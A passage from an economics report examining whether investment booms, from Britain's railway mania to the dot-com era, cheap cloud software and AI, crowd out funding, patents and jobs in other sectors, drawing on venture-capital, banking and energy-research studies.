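The railways probably still made the panic worse. Merchants who had paid calls on railway shares had less cash when the gold drained away, and according to the New York Fed's history, the collapse in railway shares created the conditions for the panic.

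The shortage of money hurt the railways too. According to the research website Railway Mania, investors struggled to make their payments and many schemes were abandoned. One report that Odlyzko cites estimated that railway companies would have spent about £64 million in 1847 if they had had no unusual trouble raising capital, about £20 million more than they did. That part of the adjustment fell on the railways rather than on other sectors.

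### The internet and telecom boom

Internet companies received 39% of American venture capital disbursements in 1999 and telecom companies received 17%, according to Gompers and Lerner. Much of the telecom boom was funded outside venture capital. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fiber networks in the United States and Europe's auctions of 3G mobile licenses cost about 100 billion dollars or euros each. The license money went to governments, so it used up companies' capacity to raise capital without funding any engineering work. He estimates the railway boom was more than ten times as large for its time.

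Gompers and Lerner write that advanced materials, energy technologies and micromanufacturing seemed promising but went without funding while venture capitalists chased the most visible fields. The same investors were backing nine competing online pet food sellers and companies that planned to lay a second cable network in residential neighborhoods. Judging by these examples, the money seems to have had better uses.

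The 1999 shares don't show that the neglected fields received less money than they would have without the boom, and Gompers and Lerner give no dollar amounts for those fields. Fields outside the internet and telecom received 44% of disbursements. If the boom doubled total disbursements, that 44% equaled 88% of what the total would have been without it.

In a review of four decades of American venture capital, Janeway and colleagues found that investment was concentrated in two broad areas, information technology and biotech. They think semiconductors are the only industry built on materials science in which venture capitalists have profited at scale. Advanced materials companies therefore had trouble attracting venture investors long before the dot-com boom and after it. The boom can't explain a shortage that lasted forty years, although it may have made the shortage worse for a few years.

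Janeway and colleagues suggest that the difference was due to customers. The Defense Department and NASA bought early computer chips and helped the industry learn to make them cheaply and reliably. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, assure drug developers that someone will pay for a successful medicine. A startup with a new alloy or fuel usually has no comparable buyer.

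Biotech did have such buyers, but by 1999 it had also recently been through a bust. Venture capitalists invested heavily in biotech in the early 1990s, sometimes funding dozens of companies with similar approaches to the same disease. Between May and December 1992, the average venture-backed private biotech company was valued at $70 million. At the end of 1993, only 42 of the 262 publicly traded biotech companies were worth more than that. Most of the companies financed then gave their investors very disappointing returns.

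Successful exits usually come seven to ten years after an investment, so limited partners would have been waiting until about 1999 to 2002 for the payoff from biotech investments made in 1992. They had reason to be wary of biotech in that period even without the internet boom. A low biotech share in 1999 would therefore be weak evidence that the boom crowded out biotech investment.

### Why the extra money didn't spread

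The internet boom also gave investors a great deal of cash they could have put into other fields. Venture funds distributed less than $4 billion to their partners in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, according to research cited by Janeway and colleagues. In the two-sector model, such an inflow lowers the displacement rate because general partners spread new money across sectors until the weakest funded projects in each earn the same return.

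Gompers and Lerner doubted that general partners behave this way. They thought a rise in venture fundraising was more likely to intensify competition for deals in the technologies investors already favor than to widen the range of companies they fund. If they are right, the model overstates the benefits of booms, and even a large inflow of new money may do little for an energy startup.

Government money sometimes went to popular fields too. The Advanced Technology Program, a federal program that supported risky research, launched major efforts in genomics and internet tools while both were attracting heavy venture funding. Gompers and Lerner argue that program managers need success stories to win approval, and that a company in a popular field is more likely to become one, whether or not it needed public help. They thought In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, did a much better job of looking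 for gaps in venture funding.

Money can also become harder to share between sectors when venture firms split up, as Institutional Venture Partners and Brentwood did in August 1999. Each firm had invested about a billion dollars in health care and information technology over several decades. A pension fund that joined either firm for its internet returns also financed its medical companies. After the split, the fund could give money to Redpoint, which planned to invest in the internet and broadband, and none to the health care partners. Medical startups no longer had to compete with internet deals inside the firm, but their backers had to raise money alone.

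### Clean technology and cheap software

Janeway and colleagues date the first clean-energy venture boom to 2004–2006, although substantial investment continued until about 2011. Venture investors then largely withdrew from the field and put far more money into software over the following years. Some people suspect that one change caused the other.

The argument that software crowded out investment in other sectors begins with cloud computing. From 2006, startups could rent computing power in small amounts instead of buying their own machines. Research that Janeway and colleagues summarize found that this greatly increased the number of young companies worth funding, because investors could find out cheaply whether an idea worked.

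A hypothetical software company costs $5 million to build, has a 5% chance of success, and will be worth $80 million if it succeeds. The expected payoff is $4 million, less than the cost, so no sensible investor backs it. If the founders can rent computers and learn for $500,000 whether the idea works, investors spend the other $4.5 million only in the 5% of cases where it does. The expected cost drops to $725,000, and the expected payoff is still $4 million.

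A battery company may have to build a pilot plant before anyone knows whether its product works at scale, so cloud computing helps it little. It now faces much stronger competition for the same money, even though its own prospects are no worse than before.

Funding startups in rounds could then magnify the shift, because early investors try to guess which companies later investors will want. A seed investor who likes the battery company will turn it down if she expects nobody to pay for the factory. Janeway and colleagues suggest that this need to coordinate can leave unfashionable sectors short of money even when some of their companies deserve it.

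Alternatively, clean energy may have been unprofitable. Timing only weakly helps distinguish the two explanations. If cheap software had drawn investors away, clean-energy investment should have started to shrink soon after 2006, but investors kept going for about five years. On Janeway and colleagues' narrower dates, however, the boom ended in the same year that cloud computing arrived. The 2008 financial crisis, in the middle of the period, would also have hurt any company that needed to borrow for a factory.

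The growth of worldwide venture investment, from less than $40 billion in 2009 to more than $250 billion in 2019, is better evidence. When the supply of capital grows sixfold in a decade, a promising field should be able to raise money even if another field is growing faster. By 1847, investment in British sectors outside the railways had almost returned to its level before their slump, even though Britain's supply of capital had grown much less. It is hard to see how software could have kept clean energy short of capital for so long unless investors also found clean energy unattractive.

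Under the two-sector model, the clean-energy projects that still got money should have earned unusually high returns if software had crowded out the rest, and low returns if the field had poor prospects. Janeway and colleagues conclude that venture capital has succeeded only in a narrow band of technologies, which doesn't include clean energy. That points to poor prospects, but it is a broad judgment about several decades, not a measurement of what clean-energy investors earned after 2006.

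Public support didn't rescue clean technology either. Janeway and colleagues cite research that found disappointing results from the Department of Energy's loan guarantees for more mature clean-technology businesses. They suggest the government might do better as a customer, as it was for computer chips, and that this might produce a longer-lasting boom.

Both explanations may hold. Poor results probably drove investors out of clean energy, and cheap software ventures gave them an alternative and little reason to return. If so, software accounts for only part of the fall in clean-energy investment in the 2010s.

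### What happened when the booms ended

Case histories can show how a boom takes money from other businesses, as when a draper pays a call on his railway shares out of his working capital. They are much worse at showing how much it takes, because each one lacks a comparison. Historians also tend to choose the most spectacular booms. One remedy would be to include technologies that never produced a bubble. Janeway and colleagues describe a study in which Goldfarb and Kirsch did this, using 58 technologies over 150 years to examine why some produce bubbles. Researchers could use a similar list to test whether neighboring industries did worse when a bubble formed.

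Each boom's end provides a partial test of whether that boom crowded out investment in other sectors. If it had been holding them back by taking their funding, they should have recovered when it stopped, but they generally didn't, at least not soon.

British railway investment fell by £31 million between 1847 and 1850. Investment in everything else also fell, by about £10 million, roughly in line with the fall in wholesale prices. The drop in railway investment therefore brought other sectors no visible gain during those three years, although their investment had passed its 1847 level by 1853.

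One reason is that investors had put their money into embankments and tunnels, which they couldn't turn back into cash. Railway shares lost 64% of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, because the new lines cost more and earned less than their promoters had forecast (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*).

Investors also became more cautious. In 1850 ordinary railway shares paid an average dividend of 1.83%, while government bonds yielded 3% or more. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) describes how the public came to distrust ordinary railway shares but willingly bought railway bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Investors who had lost money moved to these safer railway securities, so their money was not available to inventors seeking risk capital.

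The internet bust hurt some companies that had nothing to do with the internet. *Boom and Bust in the Venture Capital Industry* (Lerner 2002) reports that American venture investment fell by more than half within a few quarters. Janeway and colleagues report that the economist Richard Townsend found that venture firms with more exposure to information technology were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as those in biotech. During downturns, venture investors also tend to favor startups that will soon cover their own costs, or to save their money for companies they already own. Both tendencies put young biotech and energy companies at a disadvantage when they are looking for their first investor.

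Estimates of a boom's effect on other sectors should therefore include the crash that follows. A biotech company might raise as much as ever while internet money is plentiful and then lose its funding in the crash, so a count that ended at the peak would show no crowding out. But a boom that brings new money into every field can also leave other sectors ahead overall, even if they lose some of that money later.

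The longest drought in venture funding followed the boom of the late 1960s, when fundraising had reached a record. Many of the investments failed in the recession that came next, and in 1975 nobody raised a venture fund in the United States. Computer companies, which investors had favored during the boom, raised $1.2 billion from share offerings in 1968 and 1969 but only $201 million from 1973 to the middle of 1978, after adjusting for inflation. Some of the companies that struggled to raise money were trying to commercialize personal computing and networking, which later transformed the industry. Gompers and Lerner thought such a long drought was less of a danger after 2000, because venture investment was still very high by historical standards even after falling by half.

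## What statistical studies of venture cycles show

Economists who study venture cycles, unlike historians of a single boom, can compare thousands of startups that raised money in busy and quiet periods. A few have found ways to separate the effect of plentiful money from the effect of new technology. Most were not studying crowding out, but their results are relevant to how readily investors change industries, what they do with extra money, and whether anyone replaces money that disappears.

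### Which investors chase a hot industry

AI would take money from biotech most directly if investors who know biotech switched to AI. In *Venture capital investment cycles*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008) used American venture investments from 1975 to 1998 to examine which investors move into an industry when its prospects improve. They treated favorable stock market signals as evidence of that improvement.

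The venture firms with the most experience in the industry increased their investment the most. Firms with little experience, and those with long experience in other industries, responded less. The extra deals did about as well as the firms' other deals, so the researchers concluded that experienced investors were responding sensibly to better opportunities.

If investors still behave this way, firms with experience in software and machine learning did most to expand AI investment, while biotech specialists mostly stayed in biotech. That would limit how much money leaves biotech in the short run. Biotech could still lose funding, because a firm can have long experience in both fields. When such a firm doubles its AI investment, the money may come from a new fund, from drawing down an old one faster, or from health care deals it would otherwise have made. The study measured only how much firms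 invested in the hot industry, so it doesn't show which investments they gave up.

Firms that invest in both fields have also become less important to biotech. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) compares American venture investment in 1985–89 and 2015–19. Drugs and medical devices received about the same share of the money in both periods, but in the later period that money came from a smaller group of specialist firms rather than many generalists. Specialists are most exposed when they raise their next fund, so biotech may now lose funding mainly through limited partners' decisions, with a delay of a few years.

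### Riskier startups in busy quarters

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tested a common criticism of venture booms, that easy money funds bad companies. Their sample was 12,285 American startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2004. They followed each company until the end of 2010 and compared those funded in busy quarters with those funded in quiet ones.

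| | Funded in busy quarters | Funded in quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents per listed company | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The patents are those the listed companies applied for in the three years after their first funding. Citations are the number of times later patents refer to these patents, a common measure of an invention's influence.

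Busy and quiet quarters differ in other ways, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also compared startups in the same industry and the same part of the period, adjusting for age, location and first-round funding. They ranked quarters by how many startups raised a first round. Startups first funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% at the 25th percentile. Among companies that listed in the same year, those first funded at the 75th percentile were valued $54 million higher at listing than those at the 25th.

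The combination of more failures and bigger successes suggests that investors took larger risks. If they had simply picked worse companies, their successes should have been smaller too. The pattern also appeared within individual venture firms, so careless newcomers arriving in good times can't fully explain it. Newcomers did do worse, however. Firms that had made at least five investments in the previous two years had much bigger successes in busy quarters. Less experienced firms had just as many extra failures, but their successes weren't clearly bigger.

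The internet bubble accounts for much of the extra failure. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out startups funded from 1998 to 2000, the link between busy quarters and failure shrank by more than half, though it remained statistically significant. The link between busy quarters and value at listing barely changed.

Their explanation for the risk-taking is that early investors worry less about who will fund the next round when money is plentiful, so they can back a company whose idea may take several rounds to prove. This fits the finding that in busy quarters investors backed younger companies and shared first rounds with fewer other firms, perhaps because they had less need of partners with money in reserve.

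### Separating money from ideas

Startups might instead be riskier in busy quarters because a new technology, such as the internet, is risky and also attracts money. To separate the two effects, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed changes in the supply of venture money that were unrelated to startups' ideas.

Researchers looked for changes in venture funding unrelated to the quality of startups' ideas by studying buyout funds, which buy established companies, often in old industries such as manufacturing, and finance the purchases largely with debt. These funds have little in common with venture funds, but pension funds and endowments often treat both as "private equity" and decide how much to put into the whole category. When they favor the category, venture firms get more money whether or not startups have better ideas. Venture firms then take one to three years to invest it.

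Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore used how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to predict how many startups would get a first round. A 10% rise in buyout fundraising predicted nearly 5% more startups. When they looked only at this predicted part of the change in venture activity, its link with failure was about as strong as before. Its link with value at listing was roughly twice as strong, although that estimate is imprecise. The link with patents also remained.

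The method assumes that buyout fundraising doesn't predict investors' appetite for risk two years later. Low interest rates could make that assumption false, since they make buyouts cheaper to finance and might also make venture investors more willing to take risks. Even so, the result is good evidence that extra money changes which startups get funded, as well as how many.

This is encouraging for other sectors if the AI boom brings money into venture capital as a whole. A pension fund impressed by AI returns may commit more to venture capital in general, and some of that money will reach general partners who invest in other fields. They might then back a more unusual drug or battery than they would in a quiet year.

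By the same reasoning, a boom elsewhere could hurt a neglected field. If the investors who fund later rounds want only AI companies, a biotech investor has to worry about later funding during a boom, just as she would in a cold market. She would then favor safe projects or not invest at all. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's study can't distinguish this kind of boom from a broad one, because it counted startups in all industries together and didn't identify which industry made a quarter busy.

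It also measured activity by the number of startups, while the AI boom is unusual mainly for the size of its rounds. Janeway and colleagues describe work by Bernstein and others on the growth of very large late-stage rounds after 2014. As late-stage money increased, fewer startups received early-stage money, and the drop was larger in industries that took in more late-stage money. The proposed explanation is that venture firms with bigger funds write larger checks instead of backing more companies, and early investors concentrate on the few startups likely to receive those checks. This evidence suggests that a boom can reduce early-stage funding for startups in its own industry as well as in others.

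### How much extra money raises prices

Extra money also changes what investors pay for startups. Janeway and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Gompers and Lerner of more than 4,000 ventures from 1987 to 1995. Gompers and Lerner tried to isolate changes in the supply of venture money that were unrelated to new technology, and found that doubling commitments to venture funds raised startup valuations by 7% to 20%.

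That response is modest, so crowding out would be hard to detect in prices. If the same relationship holds within a single sector and works in both directions, losing a fifth of biotech's venture money to AI would lower biotech valuations by only about 2% to 6%. A few failed drug trials or a small rise in interest rates could easily have as large an effect, so stable valuations would be weak evidence that biotech had lost no funding to AI.

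A weak price response may also make displacement worse. In the two-sector model, a sector that loses funding recovers some of it because its remaining projects look cheaper and attract new investors. If prices hardly move, those investors have little reason to invest. But the study's valuations covered venture capital as a whole, and prices in a small field with few specialist investors might respond differently.

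### What a venture dollar achieves in a hot industry

Displacement matters more if the money does less good in the booming industry than it would have elsewhere. Gompers and Lerner tested whether booms weaken the effect of venture money on patenting. They used annual data on twenty American manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. They compared patenting with venture investment and companies' research spending, controlling for differences between industries and years.

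Under normal conditions, a dollar of venture capital had the same estimated effect on patents as $13.57 of corporate research. In the 1% of industry-years with the most venture investment, the figure was $11.53, a statistically significant drop of about 15%. Venture money still appeared to be far more productive than corporate research, even at the height of a boom.

Both figures are probably too high, because scientific breakthroughs both attract venture capital and produce patents. When Gompers and Lerner allowed for this, the estimated effect of venture capital fell, but the gap between normal and boom periods stayed about the same size and so grew in percentage terms. An earlier study on which they based their method made similar corrections and put the average effect at three to four times that of corporate research.

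The hot group is also very small. Twenty industries over 28 years give 560 industry-years, and 1% of that is five or six. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of episodes, and it excludes the boom of 1998 to 2000, for which patent data were not yet available. It supports the view that booms somewhat reduce the effect of venture money, but it doesn't justify applying the 15% figure directly to AI.

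With that caution, the two estimates do allow a rough calculation of when a boom would reduce patenting overall. Each extra dollar in the hot industry adds as many patents as $11.53 of corporate research. If the displacement rate is *d*, other industries lose *d* dollars, each worth $13.57 of research:

net effect = 11.53 − 13.57*d*

The net effect is positive as long as the displacement rate, *d*, is below about 0.85. At a rate of 0.5, a boom dollar yields a net gain equivalent to $4.74 of research, while at a rate of 1 it yields a net loss of $2.04. A boom could therefore reduce patenting in its first year or two, when supply is nearly fixed, and raise it later. The corrected estimates would lower the threshold because they show a wider percentage gap between hot and normal industries. The calculation also gives every patent equal weight, regardless of what the patent covers.

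Gompers and Lerner found venture money less effective in booms, while Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that startups funded in busy quarters patented more. These findings can both be true because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted patents only for companies that went public, and those funded in busy quarters could have more patents each but fewer per dollar invested. Of 100 startups funded in a busy quarter, about 10 went public, with 65 patents between them, compared with about 13 companies and 70 patents for a quiet quarter. The busy-quarter companies had also raised more money before going public, $51 million on average against $32 million.

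The busy quarter did better on market value, however. Its 10 listed companies were worth about $3.8 billion in total, compared with about $2.6 billion for the 13 from the quiet quarter. These are simple averages that don't adjust for how high the stock market was when each company listed. But they suggest why investors might prefer busy periods even if society gets no more inventions for its money.

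### When money becomes scarce

Early-stage startups suffer most in a downturn. In *Financial Distancing*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) found that early-stage venture activity in the United States fell by 38% in the first two months after Covid-19 arrived, while late-stage activity changed little. They found the same early-stage sensitivity in recessions from 1976 to 2017, when investors could meet founders freely. Lockdowns might still explain some of the 2020 drop, since investors couldn't meet new founders in person but already knew their older companies.

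Two revisions of the study, *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* and later *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, used four decades of patents to examine how the cuts affected innovation. Venture-backed startups were two to four times as likely as other patent holders to produce the most influential patents. Their innovation also rose and fell with the economy more than innovation in general did. In downturns, investors in the main venture hubs became more likely to move early-stage money to less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit.

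This fits Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's account of booms, in which investors back riskier startups when they expect more funding to follow, and those startups are the most vulnerable if it doesn't. An AI crash might therefore be especially hard on young companies with ambitious science, including those in other fields that had gained from the boom. The study doesn't show how large this effect would be, because it examined recessions across the whole economy, and an AI crash might happen without one.

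Chen and Ewens's *Venture Capital and Startup Agglomeration* (2025) examines whether startups can find other funding when one kind of limited partner withdraws. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators restricted banks' investments in venture funds under the Volcker Rule. Because the rule was meant to make banks safer and had nothing to do with the quality of startups, it resembles an experiment in which researchers remove part of the funding and observe the effects.

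Venture firms that had depended more on banks raised smaller funds and were less likely to raise another fund. Other limited partners didn't make up the difference. Startups in the affected regions raised less money at lower valuations, and some moved to other states.

This is evidence against the idea that the supply of capital is so responsive that displacement hardly occurs. But the rule did the most damage in regions that had little venture capital to begin with. A drug developer in Boston, with dozens of specialist investors nearby, would probably find a substitute more easily than a startup in a state with three venture firms. A hydrogen or advanced materials company may be closer to that startup's position wherever it is, because few firms invest in its field.

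The study shows that startups suffer when their investors lose funding from limited partners. For crowding out to occur, a boom in another sector must also cause limited partners to cut that funding, which the study doesn't show.

### Four decades of software and medicine

Janeway and colleagues describe a forty-year concentration of American venture capital in information technology and biotech, which began long before the AI boom. Any estimate of how much investment AI has displaced has to use that uneven division as its baseline.

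The mix of venture investment did change within those forty years. Lerner and Nanda report that hardware, broadly defined to include computers, semiconductors, telecom equipment, materials and energy, received 42% of venture dollars in 1985–89. Software and services together received nearly as much. By 2015–19, investors had shifted heavily from hardware to software and services.

Charles River Ventures, founded in 1970, is an extreme example. Its first fund of nearly $6 million backed 18 companies, including makers of an electric car, high-strength fabric for balloons, equipment for pig farms and birth control for dogs. Only eight worked in communications, information technology or human health. By December 2019, about 90% of the firm's listed investments were in information technology, and about 5% were in health care, materials and energy combined.

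Patents are similarly concentrated. From 2008 to 2017, the ten most common technology classes accounted for 48% of patents filed by venture-backed companies, while the top ten accounted for 24% of everyone else's.

Returns are the simplest explanation. Lerner and Nanda cite an index of venture deals from the end of 1991 to September 2019, before fees:

| Field | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Software | 24% |
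| Hardware | 17% |
| Health care | 13% |
| Clean technology | 2% |

Over nearly 28 years, a dollar earning 24% a year would have grown to about $390, compared with about $1.70 at 2%. The gap between fields was particularly wide in the last decade. The ranking deserves attention even though no investor could have held every deal in the index.

The average return of 2% on clean-technology deals also suggests that investors more likely left clean energy after 2006 mainly because its prospects were poor than because cheap software drew them away. If software had crowded out clean energy, the deals that still got funded should have had high returns. The evidence isn't conclusive, because crowding out concerns the next company in line for money, and a few expensive failures can lower the average even if that company had good prospects.

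A technology can be useful even if investments in it earn low returns. Lerner and Nanda attribute much of the difference in returns to how quickly investors can learn whether a company will succeed. This favors software over batteries, especially for a fund that has to return its money in about ten years. Biotech is a partial exception because the drug approval and payment system lets investors estimate what a successful medicine will earn.

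Only 309 of the 12,285 startups in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample made industrial goods and materials. They failed less often than average (20% compared with 27%) and went public slightly more often (13% compared with 11%). But their median value when they went public was $84 million, compared with $151 million for all companies. Venture firms earn most of their profit from a few enormous successes, so a field that produces many modest ones may have trouble attracting venture investment even when no other field is booming.

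These preferences also have more effect because a few firms raise much of the capital. Lerner and Nanda counted 985 venture firms that had invested in an American startup in 2018. The largest 50 had raised half of the $284 billion the group raised over five years. If those 50 firms shift toward AI, early-stage investors who rely on them to fund later rounds may pull back from other fields before the large firms have rejected any companies there.

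### Losses outside the hot market

Most of these studies measure what happens inside a hot market. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data include only startups that raised money, so a battery company that failed to raise a first round in 1999 isn't in them. Gompers and Lerner estimated how venture money in an industry affected patents in that industry, but not whether heavy investment in computers reduced investment in chemicals. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues studied investment entering hot industries but didn't track money leaving others.

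Researchers could use some of the same data to look for losses in other sectors. They could count the startups funded each quarter separately for the booming industry and all others, and use a shock that affected only the boom. Buyout fundraising wouldn't work as that shock, because it raises the supply of money for every field. A better comparison would follow similar biotech companies whose investors had different amounts of money in the booming sector. If companies with heavily exposed investors raised less than the rest, that would be evidence of displacement, provided that they couldn't find other backers.

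## Studies that measure displacement directly

A few economists have measured how a surge of money into one activity affects others. They have studied cities that received venture capital, banks that made mortgage loans and companies that took up energy research. They mostly found displacement between activities that relied on the same scarce resource, such as a city's workers or a bank's capacity to lend.

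### Venture capital and other local industries

*The Silicon Valley Syndrome* (Kwon and Sorenson, 2021) tests whether venture capital gives cities a local version of Dutch disease. It follows 1,252 industries in 359 American metropolitan areas from 2003 to 2012, using a federal employment census that covers more than 95% of jobs.

The study first separated tradable industries, which can sell to distant customers, from local services such as restaurants and clinics. It then split the tradable industries into venture-funded industries, defined as those that had received more than 1% of all venture dollars between 1997 and 2012, and the rest.

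Startups spend their money gradually, so Kwon and Sorenson added up the venture capital each region had received over five years. They estimated the equation

ln(jobs) = *β* × ln(venture capital) + *γ* × ln(population) + industry effect + region effect + year effect

with a separate *β* for each group of industries. The industry effect allows for industries that were shrinking everywhere. The region effect covers lasting local features such as universities, and the year effect covers national recessions. For tradable industries outside venture capital, *β* was −0.0267. Doubling venture capital adds 0.693 to its logarithm, so the equation predicts about 1.9% fewer jobs.

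| Industry group | Business locations after a doubling of venture capital | Jobs after a doubling of venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tradable, venture-funded | +0.8% | +1.5% |
| Tradable, not venture-funded | −1.6% | −1.9% |
| Local services | +1.3% | +1.3% |

In the average region, the funded industries gained more than 1,000 jobs and the other tradable industries lost about as many. The displacement rate within the tradable sector, measured in jobs rather than dollars, was therefore close to 1. Most of the region's net job growth came from local services.

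These small percentages add up because regions differ widely in how much venture capital they receive. Among regions that receive any, the 90th percentile is nearly five doublings above the median. The estimate implies that a region at the 90th percentile would have roughly 9% fewer jobs in the unfunded tradable industries than one at the median.

Early-stage funding had stronger effects. Doubling the number of first funding rounds was associated with 7.3% fewer jobs in those industries. Kwon and Sorenson point out that mature startups spend much of their money elsewhere, as Uber did when it subsidized drivers in dozens of cities. A billion-dollar round that an AI laboratory spends on computing may likewise affect local employers less than the same sum divided among hundreds of young companies.

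### Did venture capital cause the losses?

Venture firms might invest where they expect growth, so Kwon and Sorenson used a shift-share instrument, which predicts a region's venture capital from its past share and the national total. For example, if a region received 2% of venture money from 1997 to 2002, and the national total later rose from $100 billion to $150 billion, its predicted amount rises from $2 billion to $3 billion. The prediction does not use anything investors learned about the region after 2002.

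The losses were larger with this method. Doubling venture capital reduced business locations in the unfunded tradable industries by about 2.9% and jobs by about 2.5%. Funded industries still gained jobs but no longer gained locations, so the money seems to have enlarged existing companies more than it created new ones. The results held when Kwon and Sorenson changed the 1% cutoff to 0.5% or 2%, and when they replaced the tradable and local categories with a continuous measure of how geographically concentrated each industry was.

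Neither method fully separates the effect of venture money from a region's long-standing specialization. If a region had many software companies and few furniture makers well before 2003, the region effect can't account for that imbalance, because it is the same for every industry. The instrument has the same weakness, because regions with a large share of venture capital in the late 1990s probably already specialized in technology. An effect for each industry within each region would solve this problem, but the equation doesn't include one.

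Changes within regions provide some evidence of displacement. Venture capital grew quickly in Ogden, Utah, and Jacksonville, Florida, and both cities lost jobs in the tradable industries that it didn't fund. Flagstaff, Arizona, and New Haven, Connecticut, had large declines in venture capital and gained jobs in those industries. Four cities are too few to establish displacement, and other local events could explain the changes in each one.

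Even if venture capital caused all of these losses, the country as a whole may have lost nothing. If a furniture maker in Austin closes because rents have risen, and a rival in Tulsa takes over its customers and hires 100 people to replace the 100 who lost their jobs, national employment in furniture is unchanged. But a comparison of the two cities would show Austin losing 200 jobs relative to Tulsa. Kwon and Sorenson suggest that other tradable industries may move to cheaper places. Their year effect would also absorb any loss that hit all regions equally, so the study can't measure a national effect in either direction.

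The study is also weaker evidence about biotech than its title might suggest. Pharmaceuticals and biological products were among the largest recipients of venture capital, so they belong to the group that gained. The industries that lost were ones that venture capitalists rarely fund. Kwon and Sorenson checked whether venture money made jobs more concentrated among the funded industries, and found a statistically significant but tiny effect. That is mild evidence against the idea that extra venture money lets software push biotech out of a city, but an overall index of concentration could miss losses in one field.

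### Housing booms and business loans

Displacement is easier to identify in banking because researchers can see which bank lends to which company. *Housing Price Booms and Crowding-Out Effects in Bank Lending* (Chakraborty, Goldstein and MacKinlay, 2018) studied American banks from 1988 to 2006. Banks active in strong housing markets made more mortgage loans and fewer commercial loans, and the companies that borrowed from them invested significantly less.

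House prices near a bank's other branches have little direct effect on a machine-tool maker that borrows from it. If those prices are rising and the company invests less than a similar one whose bank works in flat housing markets, the bank is the most likely reason. The effect was strongest for borrowers and banks that were already short of capital, which weaker demand for loans wouldn't readily explain. Further tests by Chakraborty and colleagues also supported the explanation that banks had turned to more profitable mortgages. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that rising prices make housing lending very profitable and that houses are easy to use as collateral.

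An earlier draft, *Do Asset Price Booms have Negative Real Effects?* (2014), reported that companies borrowing from smaller, more regional banks cut investment the most. These companies probably had the fewest other sources of credit. *The real effects of the bank lending channel* (2021), by contrast, points out that large, mature companies may not be short of credit in good times. If one bank turns them down, they can borrow from another. A study that compares lenders can therefore find a large drop in a bank's loans even when its customers' total borrowing has hardly changed.

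Housing booms don't always crowd out business lending, either. Spain's boom of the early 2000s slowed credit growth for companies outside housing in its first years, but eventually raised it. This may be because the boom first used up banks' limited capacity to lend and later enlarged it. The sequence resembles the two-sector model, in which displacement is high until new money arrives. In the United States, too, comparisons within counties suggest that rising property prices led banks to lend more to small businesses between 1997 and 2006.

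A venture firm choosing between AI and biotech resembles a bank choosing between mortgages and commercial loans, but some differences would make displacement worse. A bank can sell its mortgages and lend the cash again, whereas a venture firm may have to hold an AI stake for years. A company that loses a bank loan may have revenue to keep it running, while a young biotech company usually has none. If the biotech company's existing investors don't join its next funding round, outsiders may take that as a sign that the science has failed.

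Other differences protect startups outside AI from displacement. Specialist venture funds can't move into AI as freely as a bank can move into mortgages, and successful AI investments may help a generalist firm raise a larger fund, part of which goes to other fields. The bank study shows that displacement occurs inside a lender, but these differences make its size a poor guide to displacement inside venture firms.

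### Energy research and what it replaced

In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) studied whether companies paid for energy research, including during its surge in the 1970s, with new money or by cutting something else. They were concerned with climate policy, since energy research benefits society less if it replaces equally useful work.

Popp and Newell first looked across industries, using American data on company-financed research in 16 industries from 1983 to 1997 and in seven industries back to 1973. In industries that did little energy research, such as food and textiles, total research didn't measurably change when energy research rose elsewhere. They concluded that money for energy research hadn't come from unrelated sectors.

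The result is imprecise. In the main estimate for 11 such industries, an extra dollar of energy research changed each industry's research by about a tenth of a cent, with a margin of error of roughly 11 cents. The study therefore can't rule out a loss of 5 cents in each industry, which would total 55 cents on the dollar. Popp and Newell also warned that some of their instruments were weak, although the finding held when they added a stronger one.

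In industries that did more energy research, total research spending rose little or not at all for each new dollar of energy research across the economy. This could mean that energy research replaced other work. But several industries shared each new dollar, so no single industry's total should have risen by the full dollar even if nothing was replaced. Popp and Newell called these results ambiguous and turned to patents, which let them examine research within individual companies.

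The study compared energy patents with other patents at 31 companies active in alternative energy and 13 active in automotive energy technology. At the alternative-energy companies, each additional energy patent was associated with a drop of slightly more than one patent in other fields. That implies complete displacement, but the estimate was statistically significant only when the equation included all the controls and a separate effect for each year. The study found no displacement at the automotive companies, which were larger and perhaps less short of money, but the smaller sample also made any effect harder to detect.

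Popp and Newell found that refining made up a smaller share of 12 oil refiners' patents in years when alternative energy made up a larger share, with a correlation of −0.70. Drilling patents followed a similar pattern from 1973 to 1987. Some negative correlations were inevitable because shares must add up to 100%, but these were much stronger than the one for pollution control. Later inventors cited the alternative-energy patents about as often as the refining patents they seem to have replaced.

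Companies therefore seem to have cut the research closest to the new work, possibly because it had become less profitable by comparison. Popp and Newell also cite a survey of Austrian companies, most of which postponed or cancelled their other research projects to make room for environmental ones after Austria introduced new standards for solvent emissions.

If venture investors behave like the refiners, AI would mainly displace investment in other software startups, not in vaccine or battery companies. A venture firm that backs both AI and biotech from the same fund is more like an energy company with a single research budget. Whether it puts less money into biotech depends on whether it sees biotech as a substitute for AI or as a way to spread its risks.

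### Competition for scientists and engineers

A boom can also draw workers away from a sector without reducing its funding. In *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, Bai (2025) linked 39,000 American startups to the online profiles of more than 700,000 college-educated workers, covering 2003 to 2018. To separate the supply of money from local demand for it, Bai predicted investment in each local industry from its investors' activity elsewhere in the country.

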